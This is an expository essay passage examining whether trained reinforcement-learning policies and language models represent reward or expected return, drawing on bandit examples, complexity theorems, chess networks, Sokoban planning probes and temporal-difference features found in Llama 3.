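The result depends on the details of the condition. If a lamp lit up above the good arm, an agent could earn 0.8 by following the lamp, without registering any rewards. Registering rewards also wouldn't help if each episode lasted only one pull, because the agent would have no later pull in which to use the evidence.

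Uncertainty about the reward doesn't always require a policy to keep track of the rewards it receives either. Suppose that the reward in the corridor is equally likely to be in cell 5 or at the wall in cell 1, and that the agent starts in cell 1. It does best to bump into the wall once and then walk right. It has to remember that it has bumped, but it doesn't need to read any reward, because a reward at the wall would have ended the episode.

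### How much does the agent have to remember?

When the agent pulls left and is rewarded, the odds that left is the good arm quadruple, because left gives a reward with probability 0.8 if it is the good arm and 0.2 if it isn't. A failure on the right also quadruples the odds. A failure on the left or a reward on the right divides them by four.

The agent can therefore keep a single counter, d, which starts at zero. The agent adds 1 after a reward on the left or no reward on the right, and subtracts 1 after no reward on the left or a reward on the right. The odds that left is good are 4^d to 1. If d is 2, for example, the odds are 16 to 1, a probability of 94%.

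Statisticians call d a sufficient statistic because, once d is known, the rest of the history gives no more information about which arm is good. The best policy pulls left when d is positive, right when it is negative, and either arm when it is zero. It never has to try the less promising arm to learn more, because both arms are equally informative here. On average, this policy earns only 0.83 fewer rewards per episode than an agent that knows the good arm from the start, however long the episode is. Over 100 pulls it earns about 0.79 per pull.

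A much cruder rule, called win-stay, lose-shift, repeats the last pull if it was rewarded and switches arms otherwise. An agent following it stays on the good arm with probability 0.8 and leaves the bad arm with probability 0.8. Whichever arm it pulled last, its next pull is on the good arm 80% of the time, and its average reward is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The agent only has to remember which arm to pull next.

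| Policy | What it remembers | Average reward per pull in a long episode |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores past rewards | Nothing about reward | 0.5 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | One of two settings | 0.68 |
| Counter that sticks at either end | One of four settings | 0.76 |
| Full counter | Any whole number | Approaches 0.8 |

An optimal policy needs the full counter or something equivalent, but most of the benefit comes from the first one or two bits of memory. A policy that performs well without being optimal may therefore contain only very coarse information about the rewards it has received.

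How quickly the reward changes also affects what the agent should remember. If the good arm never changes, an agent that has been rewarded on the left arm 20 times in a row would need 21 failures there before it preferred the right. If the arms have a 5% chance of swapping after every pull, the best policy switches arms after two failures in a row, even when they follow a very long run of rewards.

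### What does the counter represent?

The counter carries information about which arm is good, which is a fact about the reward function, but it doesn't record how much reward the agent has received. A reward on the left and no reward on the right both set it to 1, so an agent that remembers only d can't tell whether its first pull was rewarded.

In other bandits, the agent needs a fuller record. If each arm has its own unknown chance of giving a reward, unrelated to the other's, it is enough for the agent to remember how many times each arm has and hasn't given one. An observer could use these counts to work out the agent's total reward and estimate each arm's average reward.

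Even then, nothing in the memory has to mark the input as reward. Suppose the two-armed bandit shows a green light whenever a pull earns a reward, but delivers all the rewards at the end of the episode. The same counter, counting green lights instead of rewards, would choose the same arms and still be optimal. Its input has to provide evidence about which arm is better, but that evidence need not be the reward.

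An agent with such a counter may also have no desire for reward. Like the agent with the Q-table in the corridor, it would ignore a notice saying that there was now a better way to get reward. (The economist Arthur Robson has used a bandit to argue that natural selection would favour a more general device, an internal utility function.)

### Nayebi's memory theorem

Nayebi, who proved the world-model theorem in the previous section, also proved a lower bound on how much an agent loses by forgetting something it needs. The bandit is one example of this more general result.

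The agent has a history of observations and actions. Each test specifies some actions and a possible result, and the agent bets "yes" or "no" on whether those actions will produce that result. Its memory may be anything computed from the history, but the history can affect its bets only through this memory. The theorem considers pairs of histories that end in the same observation, so the agent can't tell them apart from the current observation alone.

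A test separates two histories by a margin γ (not the discount factor) if the result has a probability of at least ½ + γ after the first history and at most ½ − γ after the second. The right bet is then "yes" after the first history and "no" after the second. If the agent's memory is the same after both, it must bet "yes" with the same probability, b. It bets wrongly with probability 1 − b after the first history and b after the second, so its average error probability is ½ for any b.

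At a margin of exactly γ, a wrong bet succeeds with probability ½ − γ instead of ½ + γ. As a fraction of the best possible chance of success, the loss is

c(γ) = 2γ / (½ + γ) = 4γ / (1 + 2γ),

and it is greater at larger margins. Nayebi concludes that

pair-regret ≥ q · c(γ) / 2.

Pair-regret is the fraction of the best possible chance of success that the agent loses, averaged over the two histories in each pair and over all pairs and tests. The symbol q stands for the probability that, for a random pair and test, the agent's memory merges the two histories and the test separates them.

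When γ is 0.3, c(γ) is 1.2/1.6, or 0.75. If q is 0.2, the agent's pair-regret is at least 0.075. The same inequality implies that an agent with a pair-regret of 0.03 has a q of at most 0.08.

The theorem is about bets on observations and doesn't mention reward. We can apply it to reward by letting the agent observe its rewards and choosing histories that differ in which reward is in force. In the bandit, suppose the left arm has just paid six times in a row in one history, and the right arm has in another. Both histories end with a payment, and they differ only in which arm paid. The left arm's chance of paying next is almost exactly 0.8 after the first history and 0.2 after the second. Pulling an arm is a bet of the required kind because the two arms' chances add up to 1. An agent whose memory merges these histories therefore loses at least 37% of the reward it could have expected from the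 next pull. This is the same loss as the drop from 0.8 to 0.5 for a policy that ignores past rewards.

A corollary deals with regimes, which are hidden conditions that determine which tests the agent is likely to face. If the right bet on the same test is a confident "yes" in one regime and a confident "no" in another, an agent with low enough pair-regret must remember something that distinguishes the regimes. A change in what earns reward can be a change of regime. But the agent can ignore changes that would not reverse a confident bet. If the bandit's rewards doubled on Tuesdays, the good arm would be the same, and the agent would not have to remember what day it was. Nayebi compares lasting internal variables that track regimes to some functions of emotion, but does not claim that they involve feelings.

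### Can a policy learn from reward after training has stopped?

Turner claims in *Reward is not the optimization target* that trained policies will not, by default, have reward as their main aim. A note added to the essay in 2023 limits this claim to model-free policy gradient methods such as REINFORCE, which adjust a policy without building a model of its environment. Critics replied that even these methods can produce a policy that itself learns from reward.

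They compare two networks that REINFORCE has trained on a bandit. The first has no inputs and has learned to pull the left arm. If an engineer freezes its weights and swaps the arms, it keeps pulling left. The second has a memory, receives its past rewards as an input, and was trained through many swaps. With its weights frozen, it pulls the wrong arm a few times after a swap and then switches to the other. REINFORCE has no model of the bandit and doesn't plan, but it has produced a policy that adapts to reward. So a training method that doesn't plan to obtain reward may still produce policies that do.

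This is a good objection to inferring a policy's aims from its training method, but it does not show that the second network values reward, since a counter would also change arms after a swap. Turner's essay defines a reward optimiser as an agent that would, for example, rather get reward without eating pizza than eat pizza without getting reward. The bandit offers no such choice, because pulling an arm has no result except the reward.

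Experiments had already produced networks of the second kind. In *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) trained recurrent networks, which carry an internal state from one step to the next, on 20,000 two-armed bandits with 100 pulls each. After each pull, the network received the reward, its own last action and the number of the pull. The researchers then froze the weights and tested the networks on new bandits. When each arm's reward probability was set independently at random, the best networks lost less reward than two standard bandit algorithms, though more than the optimal method. When the researchers removed only the reward input, performance fell to chance, even on the easiest bandit, where one arm gave a reward with probability 0.9 and the other with 0.1.

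In another of their tasks, the network used the size of a reward as information. There were eleven arms and five pulls. One of the first ten arms gave a reward of 5 and the other nine gave 1. The eleventh gave between 0.1 and 1, and the amount identified the best arm, so a reward of 0.2 meant that arm 2 was best. On the first pull, the eleventh arm was worth 0.55 on average and any other arm 1.4. The trained network pulled the eleventh arm first and then went straight to the best one, for an average total of 20.55. Trying the first ten arms one by one would have earned 11. The network gave up immediate reward to get more later, as an agent pursuing total reward would. But it used the small reward from the eleventh arm only to tell which arm to pull next.

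Wang and colleagues also tested whether model-free training could produce behaviour that looks like planning. In their task, action A led to room 1 three times out of four, and action B led to room 2 equally often. One room usually gave a reward and the other usually didn't. Suppose the agent chooses B, lands in room 1 by chance, and is rewarded. A simple learner repeats B because reward followed it, whereas a planner switches to A, which leads to room 1 more often. The network chose as a planner would. Wang and colleagues caution that this pattern has other explanations. For example, a network could use a counter to track which room is usually rewarded and have a fixed habit of choosing A for room 1 and B for room 2.

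Mikulik argued in 2019 that a policy normally makes its decisions without using the reward signal, and later studied networks that do receive it. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues trained recurrent networks on fourteen small tasks with calculable optimal policies, including four bandits. The networks earned almost exactly as much reward as the optimal policies. The researchers then translated each network's internal state into the sufficient statistic that an optimal agent would have after the same pulls. The translation worked well, and an optimal agent given the translated state performed about as well as the network.

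Translating in the other direction was less reliable, probably because the networks stored more information than the task required. For example, an optimal agent predicting coin tosses ends up in the same state after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads, but a network may not. On the bandits, the internal states of untrained networks could also be matched closely to the optimal agent's. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that a large recurrent network tends to have a different internal state for every history, even before training. Finding the counts inside a network therefore doesn't show that it uses them to choose an arm. Removing the reward input, as Wang and colleagues did, gives better evidence that past rewards affect the choice.

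A comment on *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning* argues that such results shouldn't be surprising. An agent that can't see everything relevant must base its actions on its history, so in a bandit it explores first and then settles on the better arm. Researchers call this "learning" because they have traditionally solved bandits with learning algorithms. The comment is right that the behaviour follows from ordinary theory, so we should also expect a well-trained policy to adapt to reward whenever its task requires it, whatever method trained it.

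### Do language models learn from rewards in their prompts?

A large language model with frozen weights can also receive past rewards as text in its prompt. Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, repeatedly gave a model the same problem along with its earlier answers and a numerical reward for each. One task was the Game of 24, in which the player must make 24 from four numbers using basic arithmetic. GPT-4.1 both answered the problems and supplied the rewards, rating each step of an answer from 0 to 3. Over 50 attempts, it solved 90% of the problems at least once. Sampling independent answers solved 49%, even though a program that could recognise correct solutions picked the best answer.

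Song and colleagues interpret this as reinforcement learning within the prompt. Performance dropped when they withheld the reward, and some of a model's attention heads (components that select which earlier text to use) gave more weight to highly rewarded answers. However, the comparison they emphasise most changed the instructions as well as the reward. In their most successful method, they told the model to alternate between trying something new and improving on its best answers, but when they removed the reward, they told it only to try something new.

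Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, changed the rewards and kept everything else the same. They used programming problems and a text game about school science experiments. One model improved as its prompt filled up with earlier attempts, and it improved almost as much when the rewards were reversed, random or missing. They then gave six models fixed sets of attempts at programming problems. In 360 combinations of model and problem, the attempts helped in 147, but true rewards beat both random and reversed ones in only 14. (Ties counted against the reward, which may have hidden some sensitivity to it.)

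The rewards did affect the models' behavior. In a closer study of one model, a high reward made it more likely to repeat an attempt and a low reward made it less likely, as reinforcement learning would. But the largest of these effects was only about 14% as large as the effect of showing the model an attempt at all. Moving the best attempt to the end of the prompt raised the model's rate of repeating it from 3% to 13%. Scrambled attempts helped about as much as intact ones, while attempts at a different problem did not help. Kwon and colleagues conclude that the models were mainly imitating examples.

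Their findings fit the condition that the bandit illustrates. A programming problem describes what the program should do, so a capable model can judge an earlier attempt without relying on the reward. In a bandit, only the rewards distinguish the arms, so a policy that ignores them can do no better than chance. A fairer test of whether language models can learn from reward would therefore use tasks whose descriptions don't let the model work out what earns it.

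In an experiment that comes closer to this, Song and colleagues asked a model to write the abstracts of papers published after its training data ended, and rewarded it for overlap with the real text. Its scores kept rising over 200 attempts, while those of methods based on sampling or written self-criticism soon levelled off. The model could not have known the exact wording, though a paper's title and subject reveal a good deal about its abstract. Kwon and colleagues did not test this kind of task, models with more than 100 billion parameters, or models trained specifically to learn from rewards in their prompts.

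## Does good control in large or unfamiliar environments require estimates of expected return?

A card with four arrows is enough for the corridor, but chess has about 5 × 10⁴⁴ legal positions. If every person on Earth stored the best move for a trillion different positions, they would cover fewer than one in 10²² of the total. A program that plays well must therefore work out most of its moves instead of looking them up. The obvious way is to estimate the expected return of each legal move and play the move with the highest estimate.

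Data from chess support the claim about lookup tables. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, collected 530 million positions from ten million online chess games. In a sample of games from the following month, only 14.7% of the positions were already in the collection, and most of those were from the opening.

But the size of the table doesn't imply that the program must estimate returns. A table of Q is even larger than a table of moves, because it needs an entry for every legal move in every position, which came to 15.3 billion entries for the same collection. So an agent in a large environment has a reason to compute its moves instead of storing them all, but it doesn't necessarily need to compute Q. In a corridor of a million cells, for example, the rule "move right" is optimal everywhere, including in cells the agent has never visited.

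A compact policy can do well only if the environment has some pattern that the policy can exploit. There are 2ᴺ ways to assign one of two actions to each of N states, but fewer than 2ᵏ programs shorter than k bits, so almost every assignment needs a program about as long as a table listing the action for each state. The pattern may be in the returns, but it may also be in the best actions or in the rules of the environment.

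### Simple policies with complicated returns

Several papers compare the circuit or network sizes needed to compute the model (the transition probabilities and reward function), the optimal policy, and Q. Zhu, Huang and Russell (2023), in *On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning*, describe an environment that amounts to a row of n lamps. At each step the agent picks two lamps and toggles each. It earns a reward of 1 for every step that begins with all the lamps off, and an episode lasts n steps.

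These rules are simple, but the return depends on whether the number of lit lamps is even, because flipping two switches never changes that. With ten lamps, four of them lit, the agent needs two steps to turn off all four and earns 8 in the remaining steps. With five lit, it can never earn anything. Researchers proved in the 1980s that a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates cannot tell odd from even if its depth is fixed and its size grows no faster than some power of n. Zhu and colleagues conclude that no such circuit can compute Q here.

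The agent can act optimally without determining whether the number of lit lamps is odd or even. It only has to turn off the first two lit lamps at each step. When none are lit, it picks the same lamp twice, which changes nothing. If a single lamp remains lit, no action can help. A small circuit of fixed depth can compute this policy.

The main result of Zhu and colleagues covers a larger family of environments, in which the agent in effect walks along a row of switches. At each step it can flip the switch in front of it or move on to the next. It earns a reward of 1 for every step it spends at the last switch with all the switches set correctly. With seven switches, three of them wrong, and 15 steps, the agent needs seven steps to walk and three to flip, which leaves five rewarded steps. The agent can act optimally by checking only whether the switch in front of it is wrong, but to predict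 its return it would have to count the wrong switches, which the same kind of circuit cannot do for long rows.

These proofs don't depend on any unproved assumption, but they rule out only a weak kind of circuit. Feng and Zhong (2023) point out in *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* that an ordinary neural network with a fixed number of layers could represent Q in the environment with the switches. They therefore built harder examples.

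### Harder constructions and their assumptions

In one of Feng and Zhong's environments, the agent sees a logical formula and can either give up, for a reward of 0.5, or try to make the formula true by setting its variables one at a time. It earns 1 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The best first action depends on whether any setting makes the formula true. Deciding this is the 3-SAT problem, which is NP-complete, meaning that a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Both the optimal policy and Q are therefore hard to compute, although the model is simple.

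In the other main example, the agent sees a diagram of logic gates and works out one gate per step. It earns a reward if the last gate outputs "true". At each step, it can just pick a gate whose inputs it already knows. Its return depends on the output of the whole circuit, and predicting that is P-complete. A computer can solve such problems in a reasonable number of steps, but researchers doubt that it could do most of those steps in parallel. Not knowing the output in advance doesn't lower the agent's return, because the agent can't change the output.

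To apply these results to neural networks, Feng and Zhong need two assumptions about TC⁰, a class of computations that includes everything a network of fixed depth, reasonable width and limited numerical precision can do. The first example requires that TC⁰ differ from NP, and the second that it differ from P. Both assumptions are unproved but widely believed. A much faster algorithm for 3-SAT would not by itself overturn the results, because it might still need more sequential steps than a fixed number of layers can perform. Even if P turned out to equal NP, both results would hold as long as TC⁰ differs from P.

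The limit holds for a network that must produce its output in one pass. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) applies the result about Q to the networks that estimate return during language model training. It suggests that estimating return may take more sequential reasoning than a shallow network can do in a single prediction.

An earlier paper, *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Dong, Luo and Ma, 2019), needs no such assumptions. It constructs an environment whose state is a number between 0 and 1, written here in binary. Action 0 shifts all the digits one place to the left and drops the first. Action 1 does the same and then adds 1 in the H-th place, where H = 1/(1 − γ). The agent receives a reward of 1 whenever the first digit is 1, minus a small penalty if it takes action 1. With H = 4, action 0 turns 0.10110… into 0.0110…, while action 1 turns it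 into 0.0111…. Action 1 slightly reduces the immediate reward but creates a 1 that will later reach the front.

The optimal policy takes action 1 exactly when the state's binary digit H + 1 is 0. As the state increases from 0 to 1, this digit alternates so often that the policy's graph has 2ᴴ⁺¹ pieces, or 2,048 when γ is 0.9 and about two million when γ is 0.95. The value function V is a fractal. Dong and colleagues prove that a network with a fixed number of layers must grow exponentially wider as H increases to achieve even 92% of the best possible return.

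This policy's complexity depends on the form of the input. An agent that received the state as a list of binary digits would need to read only one digit, whereas V depends on all of them.

| Environment | Model | Optimal policy | Optimal Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamps or switches | Simple | Simple | Too hard for small AND/OR/NOT circuits of fixed depth |
| Formula | Simple | NP-complete | NP-complete |
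| Logic gates | Simple | Simple | P-complete |
| Shifting digits | At most three straight pieces per action | 2ᴴ⁺¹ pieces | Fractal |

Feng and Zhong suggest that the model is usually the simplest of the three, followed by the optimal policy and then Q. Unless there are a great many actions, some optimal policy is at most slightly harder to compute than Q, because comparing the Q-values of the actions is enough to find an optimal one. The model is not always the simplest, as Feng and Zhong acknowledge. If an environment has complicated physics and no rewards, Q is zero everywhere and any policy is optimal.

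An agent's policy can still be more complicated than its Q-function. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) describes an environment in which expert policies have simple Q-functions, no matter how complicated the policies are. Similarly, an agent in an environment without rewards could follow an arbitrarily complicated policy, and its Q-function would be zero everywhere.

### Is Q more complicated in practice?

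*Approximating a Policy Can be Easier Than Approximating a Value Function* (Anderson, 2000) gives a small example in which learning Q harms control. An agent has to cross a row of 13 states. One action moves it forward in states 1 to 4 and the other from state 5 onwards, so the best policy switches actions only once. Most steps carry a penalty of 1, but entering states 8, 9 and 10 carries penalties of 7, 6 and 5.

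Anderson used two learning algorithms to train a network with a single hidden unit, which can represent one smooth step. That is enough for the policy but not for Q, which also changes steeply around the heavily penalized states. An algorithm that adjusted the policy directly soon settled close to the optimum. Q-learning, which updates estimates of Q much as in the corridor example, had a nearly optimal policy after 33,000 episodes but then lost it. As the estimates for the heavily penalized states improved, the switch in preferred action moved to a different point along the row, and the agent could no longer get past state 5. The network kept alternating between this policy and the nearly optimal one. With a second hidden unit, Q-learning solved the task.

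Anderson offers this only as an illustration, but the explanation applies more widely. Q has to represent both the boundaries between regions with different best actions and all the variation in return within those regions. *A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes* (2026) likewise defines the complexity of V separately from the complexity of the optimal decision rule.

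An agent can also compare actions without estimating their full returns. Dayan and Singh consider a maze in which every move carries a penalty. V ranges in magnitude up to the greatest distance from the goal, but the "advantages" of moves, which measure how good they are relative to one another, are typically only −1, 0 or 1. An agent that stored only the advantages would represent differences in return but not its distance from the goal.

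To study more realistic tasks, Feng and Zhong trained agents to control four simulated bodies, including a humanoid and an ant. They fitted networks of various sizes to each environment's rules, the trained agent's policy and its estimates of expected return (Q). In every case, the networks fitted the rules best, the policy less well and Q worst. However, the trained agents were used in place of optimal ones, so the experiment measures how hard it is to copy the trained agents' behaviour and estimates.

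Dong and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with piecewise linear rules, using at most four pieces per action, and 8.6% of them had optimal policies with more than 100 pieces. In another environment, generated to fluctuate more, the optimal policy had 765 pieces, while Q, the expected return from each action in each state, had about 40,000. Q-learning failed there even with 16,384 hidden units, but using the learned Q estimates to plan three steps ahead brought the reward close to the optimum. This favours agents that compare returns, at least when they can also plan. However, they found no realistic environment where Q was too complex for a sufficiently large network to represent well.

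### Chess without search

Chess allows a more direct comparison of networks that estimate return and networks that only choose moves. Ruoss and colleagues trained networks to imitate Stockfish 16, a leading chess program that searches through possible continuations. The networks do not search. One type receives a position and a legal move and predicts Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning after that move, which is Q if a win counts as 1. A second predicts V, the chance of winning from a position, and the player tries each legal move and picks the one that gives the opponent the lowest predicted chance of winning. A third predicts Stockfish's move directly, so the player need not compare estimates of return.

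The largest network that predicted Q had 270 million parameters and reached a rating of 2,895 against humans in fast online games, which is grandmaster level. Ruoss and colleagues used smaller networks to compare the types. The ratings below are Elo ratings, where a 250-point lead means winning about 81% of the available points.

| Network predicts | Puzzles solved | Elo lead over the move predictor, same games | Elo lead, same number of training examples |
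|---|---|---|---|
| Q | 83.3% | 492 | 252 |
| V | 77.5% | 257 | 264 |
| Stockfish's move | 65.7% | 0 | 0 |

Predicting return clearly helped, even with equal amounts of data. But a network trained only to predict the move Stockfish chose gets no information about how good the other moves were, and Ruoss and colleagues think this may explain much of the gap between the lower two rows. The players that estimate return also run their network once for every legal move, or about 30 times a turn, while the move predictor runs once.

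The same paper tested AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, two programs that learned by playing against themselves. Each has a policy output, which suggests moves, and another output that estimates the result of the game. Without search, AlphaZero had a tournament rating of 1,777 when it chose moves using its policy and 1,992 when it used its estimates. Leela's ratings were 2,292 and 2,418, but it took 117 milliseconds per move with the estimates and only 4 with the policy. With a search that combined both outputs, Leela reached 2,858.

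Since then, policies that choose a move in one pass have become much stronger. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) studies BT4, a version of Leela whose policy alone plays at grandmaster level and won all five games against a human rated above 2100. *Chessformer* (2026) presents a successor with 191 million parameters that can also choose its move from the policy output alone, and *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) treats this design as the strongest of the networks that play almost without search. So the advantage Ruoss and colleagues found for explicit estimates does not reflect a general limit on policies.

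Search still adds a great deal of playing strength. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) reports a rating of 1,658 for a network playing from its policy and 3,251 for the same network making 100,000 searches per move. The search both looks ahead and uses estimates of the game's result, so the difference doesn't show how much the estimates contribute.

Accurate estimates can also leave an agent with no basis for choosing between moves. If several moves win with near certainty, the network gives them all the highest score. Ruoss and colleagues' player sometimes switched between different ways of winning and failed to finish the game, much as an undiscounted agent in the corridor gains nothing by finishing sooner. They had to use Stockfish to choose among the winning moves.

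### Substitutes for estimates of return

The rule for the lamps covers every possible arrangement and requires no estimates. Networks can learn such general rules from examples. Ruoss and colleagues never gave the move predictor the rules of chess, but in unfamiliar puzzle positions its top-ranked move was legal 99.6% of the time.

Where no short rule is good enough, an agent can imitate a planner, as Leela's policy output does. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) explains that a search chooses each move in the training games, and that the policy learns to match how often the search explored each option. The search relies on estimates of the result, so these shape the policy during training, but the policy does not have to reproduce them when it plays. (The two outputs share most of one network, however, and the shared part may contain such estimates.)

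Imitation is less reliable in unfamiliar situations. *Beyond Search-Imitation* notes that Leela's training games come from a player with search, while a weaker player without search gets into different positions. The paper proposes further reinforcement learning, in which the network plays against itself without search and is rewarded according to the result. The network can then learn from its own mistakes, but this procedure doesn't require it to predict the result before it moves.

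An agent with a model can also search for a subgoal. To find a forced checkmate in three moves, a program can try each of its own moves and every reply, and test whether the final position is checkmate. It needs the rules and a description of checkmate, the rewarded outcome, but it doesn't have to estimate a probability or a return. Similarly, a robot in a maze could search for a route to a key and then a route from the key to a door.

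The distinction is less clear if the robot counts steps to find the shortest route, because with discounting the shortest route has the highest return, and the step count serves the same purpose as an estimate of return. Subgoals can also conflict. A chess player may have to choose between winning a pawn and protecting the king, and a robot between a short route that may be blocked and a long one that is safe. A fixed order of priority settles some choices, but others depend on how much is at stake and how likely each outcome is. For those, an agent benefits from putting its options on a common scale, as Spurrett argues that animals do.

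### When does the best action reveal the return?

None of these theorems proves that a good policy must estimate return. The examples with lamps, switches and logic gates show that Q can be hard to compute even when acting well is easy. The examples with the formula and the shifting digits show only that a good policy can be hard to compute.

The formula comes close, because the agent can take 0.5 and give up. It should try only if its expected return from trying is above 0.5, so an optimal first action shows whether that return is above or below 0.5. A chess player faces a similar choice when the opponent offers a draw. In backgammon, a player may propose to double the stakes, and the opponent must either concede the original stake or play on for twice as much. Leaving aside later doubles and wins that count extra, the opponent should play on if their chance of winning is above 25%. A program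 needs this kind of information to respond optimally to such offers, though it could do without it if it only chose moves.

Suppose someone in the corridor may offer the agent any amount x to stop where it is. An optimal agent accepts in cell 1 if x is above 0.729, in cell 2 if x is above 0.81, and so on. By varying x, an observer can find the exact expected return in each cell, so a policy that responds optimally to every offer in every state must carry complete information about V.

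With few states and few possible offers, a stored table of responses would again be enough. In an environment as large as chess, with finely graded offers, an agent would most naturally estimate the expected return and compare it with the offer, though no theorem rules out every other method.

Most control tasks include no such offers, so an agent can often manage knowing only how its options rank. Estimates of return are most useful when good actions depend on distant or uncertain consequences that no short rule captures, and the agent lacks the time to search to the end of the task. Chess is an example, but even there a player estimates the chance of winning, which it could do without knowing that training had involved rewards.

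## Do trained networks and brains contain estimates of reward or return?

The theorems don't establish what training produces, so researchers have looked inside trained networks and brains. They have found many signals that track expected return or something close to it. It is harder to show that a system uses such a signal to choose its actions, and harder still to show that the system is pursuing reward.

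### Probes and interventions

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict some quantity from a network's internal activity. If it succeeds, the activity carries information about that quantity. A probe could learn to read expected return from the internal states of the Q-comparer in the corridor, but it could also do this with an agent that follows the card of four arrows. That agent registers which cell it is in, and the cell determines the return, so the probe only has to learn that cell 1 means 0.729, cell 2 means 0.81, and so on. To guard against probes that work out the quantity themselves, researchers favour very simple ones, which can do little calculation, and compare them with probes trained on the network's raw input.

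In an intervention, researchers change the internal activity and check whether behaviour changes as predicted. If an engineer raises the Q-comparer's entry for moving left in cell 2 from 0.6561 to 0.9, the agent turns left. The card has no such entry. The prediction needs to be specific, because damage to almost any important component makes an agent perform worse. Even a successful intervention doesn't show that the agent pursues reward. The Q-comparer passes this test but would still ignore a notice that the reward had moved.

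### Do the plans of a Sokoban agent involve reward?

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a recurrent network that had learned to play on an eight-by-eight board with four boxes. Nobody had given it a model of the game or a planning procedure.

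Researchers probed the network's activity separately for each square of the board. One set of probes predicted whether the agent would later step onto the square and from which direction. Another predicted whether it would push a box off the square and which way. Both sets did far better than probes trained on the board itself. Together, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The network seemed to extend these routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time, and it sometimes replaced a route that turned out to be blocked. The predictions also became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before its first move.

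For the intervention, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They then added two patterns to the agent's activity, the one that the probes associated with "never step here" along the short route and the one for a first step along the long route. The agent took the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer they altered, compared with about 30% when they added random patterns of similar size. Similar changes to a box's planned route worked in 56% to 81% of cases.

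This is good evidence that the network forms plans and acts on them. But the plans that the probes decode consist of moves and pushes that lead to the targets, where the rewarded outcome occurs, and nothing in them represents the reward. The preference for short routes could arise without comparing returns, because a search that extends routes one square at a time will usually complete the shortest one first, without scoring any of them. Bush and colleagues argue that the agent evaluates its plans, since it improves bad ones and reassigns boxes to different targets. A check for blocked routes would explain some of this. Deciding which box should go to which target might require a score, but the experiments don't show what that score would measure.

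The agent may also have an estimate of return that plays no part in these plans. Bush and colleagues largely followed the training set-up of an earlier study by Guez and colleagues, which trained part of the network to predict return.

### Actor-critic training

This method is called actor-critic training. The actor is the policy. The critic learns to estimate V, the expected return from each state, and its estimates help to train the actor. After each move from a state s to a state s′ with reward r, the algorithm calculates the temporal-difference error,

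δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

which is positive if the move turned out better than the critic expected. The algorithm then makes the move more likely if δ is positive and less likely if it is negative, and it adjusts V(s) in the same direction.

Suppose the critic in the corridor estimates V as 0.5 in cell 3 and 0.8 in cell 4. The agent moves right from cell 3 and receives no reward, so δ is 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.5, or 0.22. Moving right becomes more likely, even though the reward is still a step away. Once the critic's estimates are correct, δ is zero for moving right, while for moving left from cell 3 it is 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9, or −0.171.

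An engineer can delete the critic after training, because the actor doesn't use it to choose actions. The weights the actor assigns to actions need not be estimates of return. *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, by the neuroscientists Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv (2021), gives the example of four actions that yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. An actor may end up with weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0 for these actions. That policy is optimal, but the weights don't show that the second action yields more than the first, or that the fourth yields as much as the third.

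In large networks, the actor and critic often share all but their last layers. Training the critic then pushes the shared layers to carry information that predicts return. A probe may therefore find an estimate of return there that the critic uses but the actor's last layer does not. Researchers could test this by altering the estimate and checking whether the action probabilities change. Even a change could be ambiguous, because the actor and critic may rely on the same information. In a maze, for example, the critic might use the distance to the exit to predict return, while the actor uses it to decide where to turn. Altering the network's representation of that distance would then change the agent's moves, even if the actor made no use of expected return as such.

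### Temporal-difference signals in a language model

A signal that tracks return is more surprising in a network that never had a critic. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) looked for such a signal in Meta's Llama 3 70B, a language model they describe as trained only to predict the next piece of text. The model played a game in which it chose left or right twice. The first choice gave no reward but determined which rewards were available for the second. The model had to learn the best pair of choices from the record of earlier rounds in its prompt, and it often did.

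The model's choices fitted a Q-learning algorithm better than an algorithm that considered only immediate rewards. Demircan and colleagues then used sparse autoencoders, networks that break down a model's activity into features of which only a few are active at a time. The feature that best matched the fitted algorithm's temporal-difference errors had a correlation of 0.58 with them and was in the 34th of the model's 80 blocks. When they set this feature to zero, the model earned less and its choices looked less like Q-learning. Removing the feature with the lowest correlation didn't make the model's choices look less like Q-learning.

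This suggests that the model uses something like a prediction error to learn from rewards in its prompt. Two further experiments make it doubtful that the signal has anything to do with wanting reward. In one, the model read the moves and rewards of a separate Q-learning agent in a five-by-five grid and predicted that agent's next move. Some of the model's features again correlated with temporal-difference errors, at 0.75 or higher, and its predictions got worse when the researchers removed four of these features. But the rewards belonged to the Q-learning agent.

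The other experiment had no rewards. The model read a sequence of names generated by a random walk around a network of connected points, and had to predict the next name. Demircan and colleagues found features that matched the errors a temporal-difference algorithm would make while learning how often each point was likely to come up in future. Temporal-difference learning can be used to learn many kinds of long-range prediction, including expected return.

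### Do language models estimate how well they are doing?

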